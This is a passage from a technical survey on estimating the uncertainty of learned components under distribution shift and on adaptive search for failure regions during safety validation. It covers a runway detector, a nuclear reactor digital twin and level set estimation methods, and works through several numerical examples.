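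A model can be accurate on inputs far from its training data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) shows this by testing a classifier on two shifts in its inputs. The classifier stayed accurate after one shift because its training data covered the area around the relevant class boundary, but it did badly after the other because it had no training data near the boundary. A fixed measure of distance cannot distinguish these cases, and the paper's method tries to learn from the data which shifts reduce accuracy.

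For images, the distance has to be measured in a space other than raw pixels. One option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. It should reconstruct familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones, but *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns that a powerful autoencoder sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well too.

Neuron activation coverage looks inside the component instead. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, extended it from classifiers to networks that predict numbers. For each neuron with output $z$ it computes a state

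$$\hat z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(z\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right),$$

where $L$ is the distance between the network's prediction and its average output on familiar data. The state thus combines how active the neuron is with how much it influences the prediction. A calibration run on familiar data produces a histogram $\kappa_i$ of the states of each neuron $i$. For a new input, the neuron's score is

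$$\Phi_i = \frac{\min(\kappa_i(\hat z_i),\, r)}{r}.$$

With a ceiling $r$ of 50, a neuron state in a histogram bar of height 200 scores 1, and one in a bar of height 5 scores 0.1. The method averages the scores within each layer, adds the averages and takes the inverse, so an input that puts many neurons in rare states gets a high uncertainty. It works on a trained network without retraining.

Activation coverage can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it is a poor guide to a network's mistakes on familiar ones. Franke and colleagues compared it with an ensemble and dropout on ten standard datasets. They made unfamiliar inputs by moving ordinary ones about four standard deviations away. Activation coverage detected these better than both other methods on six datasets, though the researchers had tuned its settings on artificial inputs of the same kind, which helped it. On ordinary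 test data, its uncertainty had the weakest correlation of the three with the network's actual errors on seven datasets.

### Predicting the error directly

Lahlou and colleagues' own method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), trains a second model to predict how large the component's error will be. With a fixed component, it has three steps:

1. Run the component on graded examples that were not in its training data, and record the error on each.
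2. Fit an error predictor $e(x)$ to these results.
3. Subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the error that noise alone would cause, which gives the epistemic uncertainty $u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$.

Suppose that at some input the true values have mean 5 and variance 1, and the component predicts 3. Its expected squared error is $1 + (3-5)^2 = 5$. Noise accounts for 1 of this, and the remaining 4 is $u$. An ensemble whose members all predict 3 would have zero variance there. DEUP can therefore detect a bias that all the members share, while no measure of their disagreement can detect it.

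Repeated measurements at the same input give an estimate of $a(x)$. If there are none, Lahlou and colleagues suggest setting $a(x)$ to 0, which overstates the epistemic part. Even when $a(x)$ can be estimated, a safety tester may not want to subtract it, because a noisy condition in which the component often fails is still a hazard.

An error predictor that gets only the raw input does poorly, so Lahlou and colleagues' method, DEUP, also gives it the local density of the training data and the variance from another estimator. DEUP then takes about as much computation as training a five-network ensemble. One test used a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how well DEUP predicted its errors on pictures of house numbers. The error predictor had not seen house numbers in training; it had learned from a classifier's errors on kinds of object deliberately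 left out of that classifier's training data. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error on the house numbers was 0.43 for DEUP, 0.38 for an ensemble and 0.29 for dropout, so even DEUP ranked many errors in the wrong order. DEUP and the ensemble were equally good at telling the house numbers from ordinary photographs.

DEUP is limited by its need for graded examples, preferably including some from the regions of interest. Where there are none, its error predictor extrapolates like any other model. DEUP resembles Thrun and Moller's competence map in this respect. It is also close to a surrogate, except that it works on the component's own inputs rather than on a few named test conditions.

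### Noise mistaken for missing data

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is meant to show whether more data would help. Estimators can mistake either kind for the other, as Ansari, Seidel and Babaei (2025) describe in *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression*.

Noise looks like missing data when the training set is small. If each member of an ensemble trains on its own small sample of noisy data, the members fit different noise and disagree. Their disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty, although noise caused it. Missing data can also look like noise, because the network has to learn the noise level from data. Where it has no data, its estimate of the noise is arbitrary and may be large.

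Ansari and colleagues deliberately caused ensembles to mistake noisy data for missing data, and the reverse. They first trained an ensemble on a smooth function with two regions left empty and two filled with random noise. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was high in all four regions, although only the empty ones lacked data. For the opposite error, they used a simulated robot arm with no noise and left out part of one joint's range, and the ensemble predicted noise in the part they had left out.

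Their remedy is to collect more data wherever either kind of uncertainty is high, then retrain. Uncertainty that disappears was epistemic, and what remains is noise. The map was correct within two rounds for the smooth function and after four for the robot arm. Both problems were synthetic, and generating new data took no effort. The remedy also requires retraining, so engineers can use it while developing a component but not after freezing it for testing.

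The noise term can also include a third kind of error, which comes from the model's shortcomings. Tangsali and colleagues trained on deterministic simulations, so their data contained no noise. The noise term of their Gaussian process was still above zero because the network could not reproduce every detail of the airflow, and they treat it as a measure of those shortcomings. A tester who mistook this error for noise would wrongly conclude that it could not be reduced.

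### A coverage check for a simulated reactor

*Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to turn such an estimate into a yes-or-no check. It examines a system that advises nuclear reactor operators during accidents. One of the system's networks estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which no sensor measures, from quantities such as pump speeds, flow rates and coolant temperatures. All the data came from simulations in which one of an experimental reactor's two main pumps slows down.

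Their check labels an input "covered" if the network's epistemic standard deviation is below a threshold and "uncovered" if it is above. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the standard deviations on the training data. To score the check, they counted an input as truly covered if the network's error on it was below the 99th percentile of the training errors.

Wang and colleagues chose this definition because the obvious alternatives failed. Different accidents look alike in their first moments, so the settings that define an accident don't show whether a given moment is familiar to the model. Checking whether each sensor reading lies within its training range doesn't account for the physical laws that connect the readings. But with this definition, the study tests whether uncertainty predicts error and provides little evidence about coverage itself.

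The first test used a simple network with dropout on 10,671 data points from accidents like those in training, more severe accidents, and accidents in which the second pump didn't speed up to compensate. The next test used more complicated accidents and a recurrent network, which keeps track of earlier readings. The estimators for this network included ten-member ensembles. The error rates below are calculated from the reported counts.

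| Network and thresholds | Share of high-error points passed as covered | Share of low-error points rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, dropout, thresholds from training data | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent network, ensemble, thresholds from training data | 12.0% | 13.3% |
| Same, with the error limit raised to 1.5 °C | 0% | 31.3% |
| Same, with the uncertainty threshold raised as well | 0.05% | 1.5% |

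There are reasons to discount the apparently excellent result in the last row. Raising the error limit moved 2,324 points from "high error" to "low error", which changed the task being scored as well as the score. The best uncertainty threshold was far above any uncertainty in the training data, because the ensemble members agree so closely there. Wang and colleagues advise caution with such thresholds, since nobody could have picked this one without accidents for which the model's errors were already known. They also appear to have tuned both thresholds on the same 14 simulated accidents that they used for scoring.

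For the simple network, the check also missed all 79 high-error points in the accidents that resembled the training data. These errors were all under 5 °C, so they did no great harm in the simulation, but they are again confident errors on familiar inputs. The overall miss rate is low only because most of the high-error points came from accidents very different from the training data.

Those accidents also made high errors common, at about 60% of all points. A component that is nearly ready for deployment fails far less often. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test conditions had high errors and the rates in the first row still held. The check would flag 98 of those 100, along with about 455 conditions in which the network was fine, so fewer than one in five flagged conditions would be a real problem. For choosing tests, that is still much better than the one in a hundred found by picking conditions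 at random, but an alarm with so many false warnings would be irritating.

### Comparisons under distribution shift

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 do not produce a general winner, and one reason is that they measure different properties. Tangsali and colleagues separate several of these. The size of the uncertainty may or may not match the size of the errors. The uncertainty may or may not be higher in the places where the errors are larger. It may or may not rise when the inputs become unfamiliar, and if it rises, it may not rise enough. For the last of these they use a growth ratio,

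$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}/\sigma_{\text{familiar}}}{\text{error}_{\text{new}}/\text{error}_{\text{familiar}}}.$$

If the error doubles on a new kind of input while the uncertainty grows by only 20%, the ratio of uncertainty growth to error growth is 1.2/2 = 0.6, and anyone relying on the uncertainty will underestimate the error.

Tangsali and colleagues trained their networks on 3,252 cars with sloping "fastback" rears and also tested them on saloon-like and estate shapes. The Gaussian process, dropout and a five-member ensemble all tended to give higher uncertainty where the predicted airflow was less accurate. The raw uncertainties were the wrong size, but multiplying them by a factor fitted on spare fastbacks made them roughly right for other fastbacks. The Gaussian process's uncertainty also concentrated around the rear of the car when the rear changed shape, as it should. The best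 method depended on the dataset and the property, so they recommend choosing an estimator for the decision it has to support.

The usefulness of an uncertainty estimate depends as much on the component as on the estimator. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests of object detectors on unusual pictures, such as tattoos of the objects they normally find in photographs. On tattoos, the detector Faster R-CNN lost about 76% of its usual performance score, and its uncertainty nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. Another detector, RT-DETR, lost about 69%, but its uncertainty hardly changed. A runway detector is also an object detector, so an estimator that works well with one design may be nearly useless after engineers switch to another.

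Absolute uncertainty values don't transfer between estimators or datasets either. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compares an ordinary ensemble, dropout and BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that needs fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. A different method gave the highest epistemic uncertainty on each of three shifted tabular datasets. A threshold tuned for one estimator on one dataset is therefore little help in choosing a threshold for another.

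Disagreement between models is more reliable as a relative measure. *ODP-Bench* (2025) examines methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, including the agreement between models. On microscope images of cells, the models' confidence was badly miscalibrated, yet agreement had a rank correlation of 0.98 with actual accuracy. On drawings and other renderings of everyday objects, where calibration was less bad, the correlation was 0.93. Disagreement can therefore give the right ranking even when its size is wrong, and a search for failures mostly needs the ranking. But these correlations concern accuracy over whole datasets, and finding the specific conditions where one component fails is harder.

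### An operational design domain for the estimator

An uncertainty estimator that fails on unfamiliar inputs gives no warning when it is most needed. In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) therefore propose that engineers specify an operational design domain (ODD) for the estimator as well as for the component. They expect the estimator's ODD to usually be wider. If a runway detector's ODD ends at 3 nautical miles, the estimator's might extend to 5 and include light fog. The detector may make errors in that extra region, but the estimator must report high uncertainty when it does.

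Sicking and colleagues describe two ways to draw the boundaries and recommend using both. Engineers set limits on named parameters, such as lighting or distance, and also collect example scenes that are clearly inside, clearly outside, or borderline. Comparing the two exposes mistakes. If a scene that everyone wants included breaks a limit, either the limit is wrong or the scene doesn't belong. If two scenes differ in an important way that no parameter describes, a parameter is missing. This comparison would help with foggy images in the LARD runway data, whose records don't mention weather. However, some image properties have no name, so no list of limits can include them.

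The requirements then become testable criteria, each with a description of the data, a measure of quality and a threshold. For the runway detector, one criterion might be that at least 95% of wrong detections on images taken from between 3 and 5 miles must have an uncertainty above the alarm level. Tests inside the component's ODD have to check the estimates of both noise and missing data, while in the surrounding region Sicking and colleagues would concentrate on missing data. The standard for a good estimate also depends on how the estimator is used. An estimator that triggers a handover to a human can reasonably err on the high side, whereas one that only collects statistics should be right on average.

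The proposal fits the evidence well. Wang and colleagues' thresholds worked for one network and failed for the next, and the failure showed up only in graded data from outside the training conditions. The proposal is also hard to carry out, because engineers have to obtain and grade data from conditions in which they never intended the component to work. Artificial inputs are simpler to obtain, but they are often too easy to detect as unfamiliar. Franke and colleagues' unfamiliar inputs lay about four standard deviations from the ordinary ones, and detecting those is much easier than noticing that a runway is 3.2 miles away instead of 3.

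A wider ODD also has an edge, beyond which nobody has checked the estimator. The margin helps when conditions change gradually, as when fog thickens, because the uncertainty has time to rise while the estimator still works. It helps less with a sudden change, such as a cracked lens. How wide the margin should be depends on how the estimator is used. A monitor that runs during operation may encounter any conditions, while a tester who searches inside the component's ODD before deployment mainly needs the estimator to work in regions with little data and under influences, such as fog, that the ODD's description omits.

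## Choosing the next test with a surrogate of failure

A team testing a runway detector may be able to run only a few hundred simulated landings. A few hundred is often enough to fit a good surrogate of failure if only two or three named parameters vary, such as distance and glide slope.

### Level set estimation

Suppose each test returns a number, such as the detector's position error in metres, and an error above 5 metres counts as a failure. The tester needs to find the conditions that lead to failure, but doesn't need to know whether the error is 9 metres or 12. Finding the inputs for which an unknown function lies above or below a threshold is called level set estimation. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) gave an algorithm for it and proved a limit on how many tests the algorithm needs. In one of the paper's examples, a boat measures chlorophyll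 in a lake to find harmful algae, and each measurement uses time and battery power.

The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. For each candidate condition $x$, this gives a predicted value $\mu(x)$, a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ and a confidence interval

$$[\mu(x) - b\,\sigma(x),\ \mu(x) + b\,\sigma(x)],$$

where $b$ sets the width. If the whole interval lies above the threshold $h$, the algorithm labels the condition as failing, and if the whole interval lies below, as working. Otherwise the condition stays unclassified. A tolerance $\epsilon$ lets an interval cross the threshold slightly and still earn a label, which saves tests but permits small mistakes. Labels are permanent, and the algorithm stops when every condition has one.

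The next test goes to the unclassified condition with the greatest "ambiguity", which is the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of the interval:

$$a(x) = b\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - h|.$$

With $b = 1.96$ this is the "straddle" rule, which Bryan and colleagues had proposed in 2005. Gotovos and colleagues' version also intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so intervals never widen. The invented example below uses the straddle rule with a threshold of 5 metres.

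| Condition | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Interval | Label | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.04 to 3.96 | works | – |
| Q | 9.0 | 1.5 | 6.06 to 11.94 | fails | – |
| R | 5.5 | 1.0 | 3.54 to 7.46 | none yet | 1.46 |
| S | 8.0 | 2.5 | 3.10 to 12.90 | none yet | 1.90 |

The next test goes to S. R's predicted error is closer to the threshold, but the surrogate is much less certain about S.

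The proof assumes that the unknown function is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the tester knows, and shows that every label is then correct to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee requires wide intervals, with $b = \sqrt{2\log(|D|\pi^2t^2/6\delta)}$ for $|D|$ candidate conditions at test number $t$. For 10,000 conditions and $\delta = 0.05$, $b$ is 5.0 standard deviations at the first test and 6.6 at the hundredth. A tester who uses 1.96 instead can label far more conditions after the same number of tests, but loses the guarantee.

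Unclassified conditions are useful in safety work because they show where evidence is missing. Some later versions classify every condition. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024), for example, labels each condition by its predicted value alone, so an untested condition gets the same kind of label as one surrounded by tests.

A search can also get stuck if its score measures only uncertainty about whether a point fails. Where the true value almost equals the threshold, the estimated chance of failure stays near 50% even after the surrogate estimates the value precisely. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) warns that the search may keep returning to such points. The straddle rule avoids this because its score is at most $1.96\,\sigma(x)$, which shrinks as results come in.

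Real conditions also vary around their intended values. An aircraft on a 3-degree approach may at times fly at 2.8 or 3.2 degrees, so a pass at exactly 3 degrees is weak evidence if the failure boundary lies at 3.1. Iwazaki, Inatsu and Takeuchi (2019), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Finding Reliable Level Set under Input Uncertainty*, treat the same problem in factories, where operators cannot set a machine's inputs exactly. Their method estimates, for each setting $x$, the probability

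$$p^*(x) = \int \mathbf{1}[f(s) \le h]\; g(s \mid x)\, ds,$$

where $g(s \mid x)$ describes how the actual input $s$ varies around $x$. It accepts a setting only if this probability is high enough, for example above 95%. In one of their illustrations, a setting with a 97% chance of a good result qualifies and one with a 66% chance does not.

### A surrogate for pass-or-fail results

Many tests return only a pass or a failure. A Gaussian process fitted directly to zeros and ones can predict impossible probabilities, such as −0.2. In Bayesian safety validation, Moss and colleagues avoid this by working with log-odds:

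1. Code a failure as $y = 1$ and a pass as $y = 0$, then move both slightly inwards, to $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The log-odds of exactly 0 or 1 would be infinite.
2. Convert each adjusted value $\phi$ to $z = \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}$, where $s$ sets how steeply predictions change between pass and failure.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the values of $z$.
4. Convert its predictions back with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-sz})$ and undo the adjustment from step 1. The result is the predicted failure, $\hat f(x)$, between 0 and 1.

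With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $s = 1$, a pass becomes −4.6 and a failure +4.6. Far from any test, the Gaussian process returns to its default of $z = 0$, a 50% predicted chance of failure, so an untested region doesn't count as safe. The predicted failure boundary is where $\hat f(x) = 0.5$. The tester chooses $\epsilon$ and $s$, so a prediction of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten such tests would fail.

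Other surrogates are possible. NASA's SYSAI tool, for instance, fits simple geometric shapes to the boundary.

### One round of Bayesian safety validation

Each round runs three new tests, one from each of three acquisition functions. Here $\sigma(x)$ is the surrogate's uncertainty, $p(x)$ is the operational profile and $t$ is the round number.

Uncertainty exploration looks for failure regions that no test has found yet. It picks the condition with the highest

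$$\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/\alpha t},$$

where the constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the influence of the operational profile fades.

Boundary refinement picks the condition with the highest

$$\big[\hat f(x)\,(1-\hat f(x)) + \lambda\,\sigma(x)\big]\,p(x)^{1/\alpha t}.$$

The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ is largest, at 0.25, on the predicted failure boundary. The term with $\lambda$ adds a small bonus for uncertainty.

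Failure region sampling computes a cautious prediction $\hat h(x) = \hat f(x) + \lambda\,\sigma(x)$, discards every condition where it is below 0.5, and draws the next test at random from the rest, with probability proportional to $\hat h(x)\,p(x)$. This concentrates tests on failures that are likely to occur in use.

The table shows one round with three invented candidates, $\alpha t = 1$, and $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Moss and colleagues used.

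| Candidate | Predicted failure | Uncertainty | Operational likelihood | Exploration score | Boundary score | Failure sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.028 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.265 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.081 |

Exploration picks A, which the surrogate predicts will pass, though that prediction is very uncertain. Boundary refinement picks B, whose score is $(0.25 + 0.03) \times 0.5 = 0.14$. Failure sampling discards A, because its cautious prediction is only $0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14$, and draws B with probability $0.265/0.346$, or about 77%, and C otherwise. It favors B because C, though more likely to fail, occurs only a fifth as often. If these were the only candidates, the round could test B twice, but in a continuous space a random draw would almost never land on exactly the same point.

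As the search goes on, the exponent $1/\alpha t$ shrinks and the operational profile matters less to exploration and boundary refinement, though failure sampling always gives it full weight. If the same three candidates came up at $\alpha t = 10$, A's exploration score would be 2.7 times B's instead of 1.2 times, and C's boundary score would rise from below A's to above it. The search therefore starts by refining the parts of the boundary that matter most in operation and refines the rest later.

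For components that can give different results when the same test is repeated, Moss and colleagues replace the two "pick the highest" rules with random draws that favour high scores. They tried the method on a simulated agent that must find its position before stopping. In one version, where failure meant never stopping, about 0.04% of ordinary runs failed, compared with about 9% of the runs their method chose.

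### Results on problems with known answers

Moss and colleagues built three two-dimensional problems in which they knew the true failure regions. "Representative" has a failure region shaped like the one in their runway detector, "Squares" has two separate square regions, and "Mixture" has three smooth ones. They fitted the same surrogate to 999 tests chosen in five ways. One was their own adaptive method, and the others were fixed designs, which don't depend on the results: a regular grid, uniform random points, and two schemes for spreading points evenly, Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling. The relative error in the table is the error in the estimated failure probability divided by the true probability.

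| Problem | Relative error, adaptive | Relative error, fixed designs | Share of tests that failed, adaptive | Share of tests that failed, fixed designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.007 | 0.26 to 0.58 | 59% | 33% to 34% |
| Squares | 0.007 | 0.17 to 0.27 | 48% | 4% to 5% |
| Mixture | 0.001 | 0.003 to 0.10 | 46% | 4% to 6% |

The surrogate was the same throughout, so these differences come from the choice of tests. Adaptive testing had a large advantage on Representative and Squares. On Mixture, a plain grid had an error of only 0.003, which left little room for improvement.

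On Representative, the surrogates built from fixed designs labelled about 99% of the space correctly, but their estimates of the failure probability were wrong by 26% to 58%. Failures there are rare under the operational profile, so a thin strip of wrong labels where inputs are likely can account for much of the total failure probability. The adaptive method labelled 99.98% of the space correctly and, more importantly, put its tests near the part of the failure boundary where inputs are most likely.

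The trade-off was lower coverage. On a scale where 1 means that every part of the space has a test close by, the adaptive method scored 0.64 on Representative, against 0.77 for the grid. A tester who is mainly worried about an unknown failure region far from the known ones might prefer the grid.

An ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, used only 90 tests on Squares and averaged five runs.

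| Acquisition functions | Share of tests that failed | Relative error | Space labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 0.04 | 98.0% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 0.94 | 96.0% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 0.22 | 96.0% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 0.18 | 98.0% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 0.25 | 96.5% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 0.10 | 97.6% |
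| All three | 30% | 0.04 | 97.8% |

Boundary refinement alone performs very poorly, with a relative error of 0.94, because it tends to find one failure region and keep refining its edge. About 5% of the space fails, so a surrogate that predicted success everywhere would be about 95% accurate, and boundary refinement was barely more accurate than that.

Moss and colleagues conclude that all three acquisition functions are important, and their results support this most clearly for finding failures. The combination found about 27 failures in 90 tests, while exploration alone found 4, and its most likely failure was far more probable under the operational profile than exploration's. Engineers who want to repair a component need those examples. The evidence is weaker for the failure probability and the map. Exploration alone estimated the failure probability with a relative error of 0.044, against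 0.036 for all three, which is a small difference over five runs, and its map was slightly better. Adding only one of the other two functions to exploration made the failure probability estimate worse.

### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues tested the detector itself in 333 rounds, or 999 simulated approaches, varying distance and glide slope. The detector missed the runway in 571 of them. The search targeted failures, so this 57% rate doesn't measure how often the detector fails in use. Weighting by the operational profile gave an estimated failure probability of 0.58%, so 999 approaches drawn from that profile would have contained about six failures.

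The failures fell into several separate regions of the map. Most of the failures the search found were fairly likely under the profile, which makes them good candidates for repair before deployment. The estimated failure probability settled after just over 400 tests. The detector's true failure regions are unknown, so the estimate's relative error can't be calculated as it was for the artificial problems. An estimate can also settle because the search has stopped finding new regions, even if some remain.

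Moss and colleagues suggest checking the simulator by flying a representative selection of the tested conditions, limited to those that are safe, and comparing the results with the simulator's. That would cover ordinary approaches but leave the steepest and lowest ones untested in the air.

### Cost, kernels and sharp boundaries

The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process surrogate grows with the cube of the number of tests, so going from 100 tests to 1,000 multiplies it by about a thousand. That is tolerable when each test is a slow simulation and only hundreds will be run. The number of parameters becomes a problem sooner. To estimate the failure probability, Moss and colleagues evaluated their surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points. With six parameters, the same spacing would need about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ points, so they recommend other sampling methods in that case.

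The results also depend on the kernel. Moss and colleagues chose a Matérn 1/2 kernel because it allows neighbouring conditions to behave quite differently. They fixed its length scale at about 0.9 for both parameters, so one degree of glide slope counts as much as one nautical mile of distance unless the tester rescales the parameters.

A surrogate can fit the overall shape of a function well and still misplace the boundary between passing and failing inputs. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth and Renganathan, 2025) shows this on a two-dimensional function with four separate failure regions. After 100 evenly spread tests, the surrogate followed the true function closely but predicted a pass for some inputs that fail, so a failure probability computed from the surrogate alone would be too low.

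Their remedy starts with contour location, which is another name for searching along the failure boundary. A common score for it is the entropy of the predicted result,

$$H(x) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the surrogate's probability of failure at $x$. This is 0.69 when $q$ is 50% and 0.06 when it is 1%. Booth and Renganathan found that the benefit of further boundary tests soon falls off. They therefore stop once the estimated failure probability levels off, draw a large sample of conditions from the operational profile, and spend the remaining tests on the ones with the highest entropy. Real results thus replace the surrogate's most doubtful guesses. They also use deep Gaussian processes, which stretch and compress the input space before fitting it and so suit functions that change quickly in one region and slowly in another. These take more computation.

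Jumps in the output are harder still for a Gaussian process, which tends to smooth over them. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, simulated a ball that rolls over a hilly track and comes to rest in one of two valleys, depending on its launch speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 only if the method finds every input in the target region and raises no false alarms. With up to 250 tests chosen by the straddle rule, the Gaussian process never reached an F1 of 0.97 on the ball. On a model of a genetic switch with four parameters, it did not reach 0.95 in any of 200 runs.

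One proposed alternative is to learn the boundary directly with a support vector machine, a classifier whose output $f(x)$ is positive on one side of the estimated boundary, negative on the other and zero on it. The usual tests for such a classifier are the points where $f(x)$ is closest to zero, but these tend to cluster on one stretch of the boundary. On a wavy boundary in two dimensions, choosing tests this way left larger gaps between the estimated and true boundaries than random testing did.

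Betti and colleagues spread the tests out by treating $\frac{\beta}{2}f(x)^2$ as the height of a landscape, with the estimated boundary as the floor of a valley. They simulate frictionless motion in this landscape, a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The slopes push a moving point back towards the valley floor but hardly slow it as it moves along the floor, so the points cover long stretches of the boundary. From about 2,000 such points, the method picks a small batch far from each other and from earlier tests. On artificial boundaries with two to six parameters, its advantage over the other classifiers grew with the number of parameters. On the genetic switch, it was the only method to reach an F1 of 0.99 in more than a negligible share of runs. The method added roughly a minute of computation per search, which is negligible compared with most simulations.

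Pass-or-fail results from a learned component always change abruptly at the failure boundary, so this warning about Moss and colleagues' surrogate is fair. Their surrogate traced the artificial boundaries almost perfectly, but they had far more tests, only two parameters and a rougher kernel than many people use. With 200 tests and four parameters, a classifier may be safer.

### Failure regions that no test reaches

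A small failure region surrounded by passing conditions is the hardest to find. With Moss and colleagues' kernel, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $s = 1$, the surrogate predicts a failure probability of about 1% halfway between two passing tests one unit apart. Boundary refinement and failure sampling would miss a narrow failure region there. Exploration might test that point, since the surrogate's uncertainty there is still about 70% of its maximum, but only after testing the emptier parts of the space.

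Of 999 tests, 333 are used for exploration. If these were chosen at random, they would all miss a failure region covering 0.1% of the space about 72% of the time. Spacing them evenly helps, but the cells of an 18-by-18 grid each cover about 0.3% of the space, so a region of 0.1% can still fit between the grid points. Adding parameters quickly makes this worse.

Tracing one failure boundary more accurately does not ensure that the search will find others. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that their method refines a boundary the initial tests have already found, and they see no obvious reason it would discover a separate one. Booth and Renganathan also place their final tests where the surrogate is already uncertain.

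Some methods build in more exploration. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) takes the best of a small set of spread-out points and climbs from there to the nearest peak in the entropy score, rather than searching the whole space for the highest one. The set differs each time, so the tests fall on different stretches of the boundary and in uncertain areas away from it. *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources* (2018) adds a third possible result, "within a tolerance of the threshold", and narrows the tolerance as the surrogate becomes more certain, so the search starts coarse and becomes finer.

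Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) also address the worry about kernels. Their method chooses the test expected to most enlarge the region where the function exceeds the threshold with high confidence, and adds a term that favours uncertain points. They prove that the search keeps exploring even if the kernel is wrong, but the proof applies as the number of tests grows without limit, so it gives little reassurance to someone who can run only 300.

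To account for isolated regions of failure, a tester can reserve part of the budget for evenly spread tests, even when their results are uninteresting, and report how large a region those tests could have missed.

### More than a few parameters

Much of the recent work on contour location concerns small problems. *Actively Learning Joint Contours of Multiple Computer Experiments* (2025), which looks for a point where several outputs reach their target values at once, covers at most three parameters and 40 tests. Operational design domains also contain non-numeric parameters, such as the airport or the type of runway lighting. *Active Learning of Computer Experiment with both Quantitative and Qualitative Inputs* (2025) handles both kinds. In a small example with 11 to 19 tests, adaptive designs found the contour more accurately than fixed ones, but no adaptive method was consistently the best.

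With hundreds of parameters, the straddle rule itself breaks down. Nearly every point is far from every test, so $\sigma(x)$ is large and almost the same everywhere, and choosing by it is little better than choosing at random. Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, deal with this by searching inside a set of small boxes:

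1. Fit one Gaussian process to all the tests, and a separate one for each box to the tests in and around it.
2. Move each box's centre to the point inside it where the predicted value is closest to the threshold.
3. Enlarge boxes whose predicted values lie on both sides of the threshold, and shrink the others.
4. Discard any box that has shrunk below half its starting volume. Start a new one where the straddle score from the overall Gaussian process is highest.
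5. Run the test with the highest straddle score inside any box, and repeat.

The tests covered eight problems with 10 to 1,000 parameters, including two from car design with 74 and 124. The method was at least as accurate as the alternatives on most of them. On the problems with 1,000 parameters, the ordinary straddle rule found almost none of the region above the threshold, and an earlier method that used a neural network as its surrogate ran out of memory. Placing new boxes at random made the results much worse when there were many parameters, so the overall Gaussian process was still useful. The searches with 1,000 parameters took more than seven hours of computing time, compared with a few minutes for the straddle rule.

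Ngo and colleagues prove an accuracy guarantee only for points outside the boxes. They argue that the boxes fill an insignificant part of the space, but the boxes cluster around the failure boundary, and a tiny share of the volume can hold a large share of real operating conditions. Their method also labels every point by its predicted value, with no "unknown" category. Their test problems return numbers, which carry more information than a pass-or-fail result.

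Cheap approximations of the test can help too. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, combine a limited number of expensive tests with many runs of a cheaper "proxy", such as a simplified simulator. A failure in the proxy may not be a failure of the real system, so they use the proxy only to correct the surrogate. For a candidate condition, they take $n$ points nearby with both a surrogate prediction $\hat y$ and a proxy result $y_s$, and $k$ more with only a proxy result. The estimated severity is

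$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat y^{\,i} - \beta y_s^{\,i}\big) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta y_s^{\,j},$$

where $\beta$ depends on how closely the predictions and proxy results vary together. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average severity of 0.6, the proxy averages 0.5 on the same points and 0.7 on the additional ones, and $\beta$ is 0.8. The estimate rises to $0.6 - 0.4 + 0.56 = 0.76$, because the proxy results suggest that the first few points were milder than is typical of the neighbourhood. If the proxy is uninformative, $\beta$ is close to zero and the surrogate's prediction stands.

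The method first narrows the candidates to conditions unlike those already tested, then keeps the ones with high estimated severity. Parashar and colleagues applied it to driving scenarios described by 384 numbers, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a vehicle detector. They report that it found up to twice as many failures as random testing and other adaptive methods. On the driving scenarios, a competing method with a Gaussian process surrogate performed worse with 170 tests. On the four-legged robot, with only 30 tests and two repetitions, the two methods found similar numbers of mild failures, but only the new method found the most severe kind.

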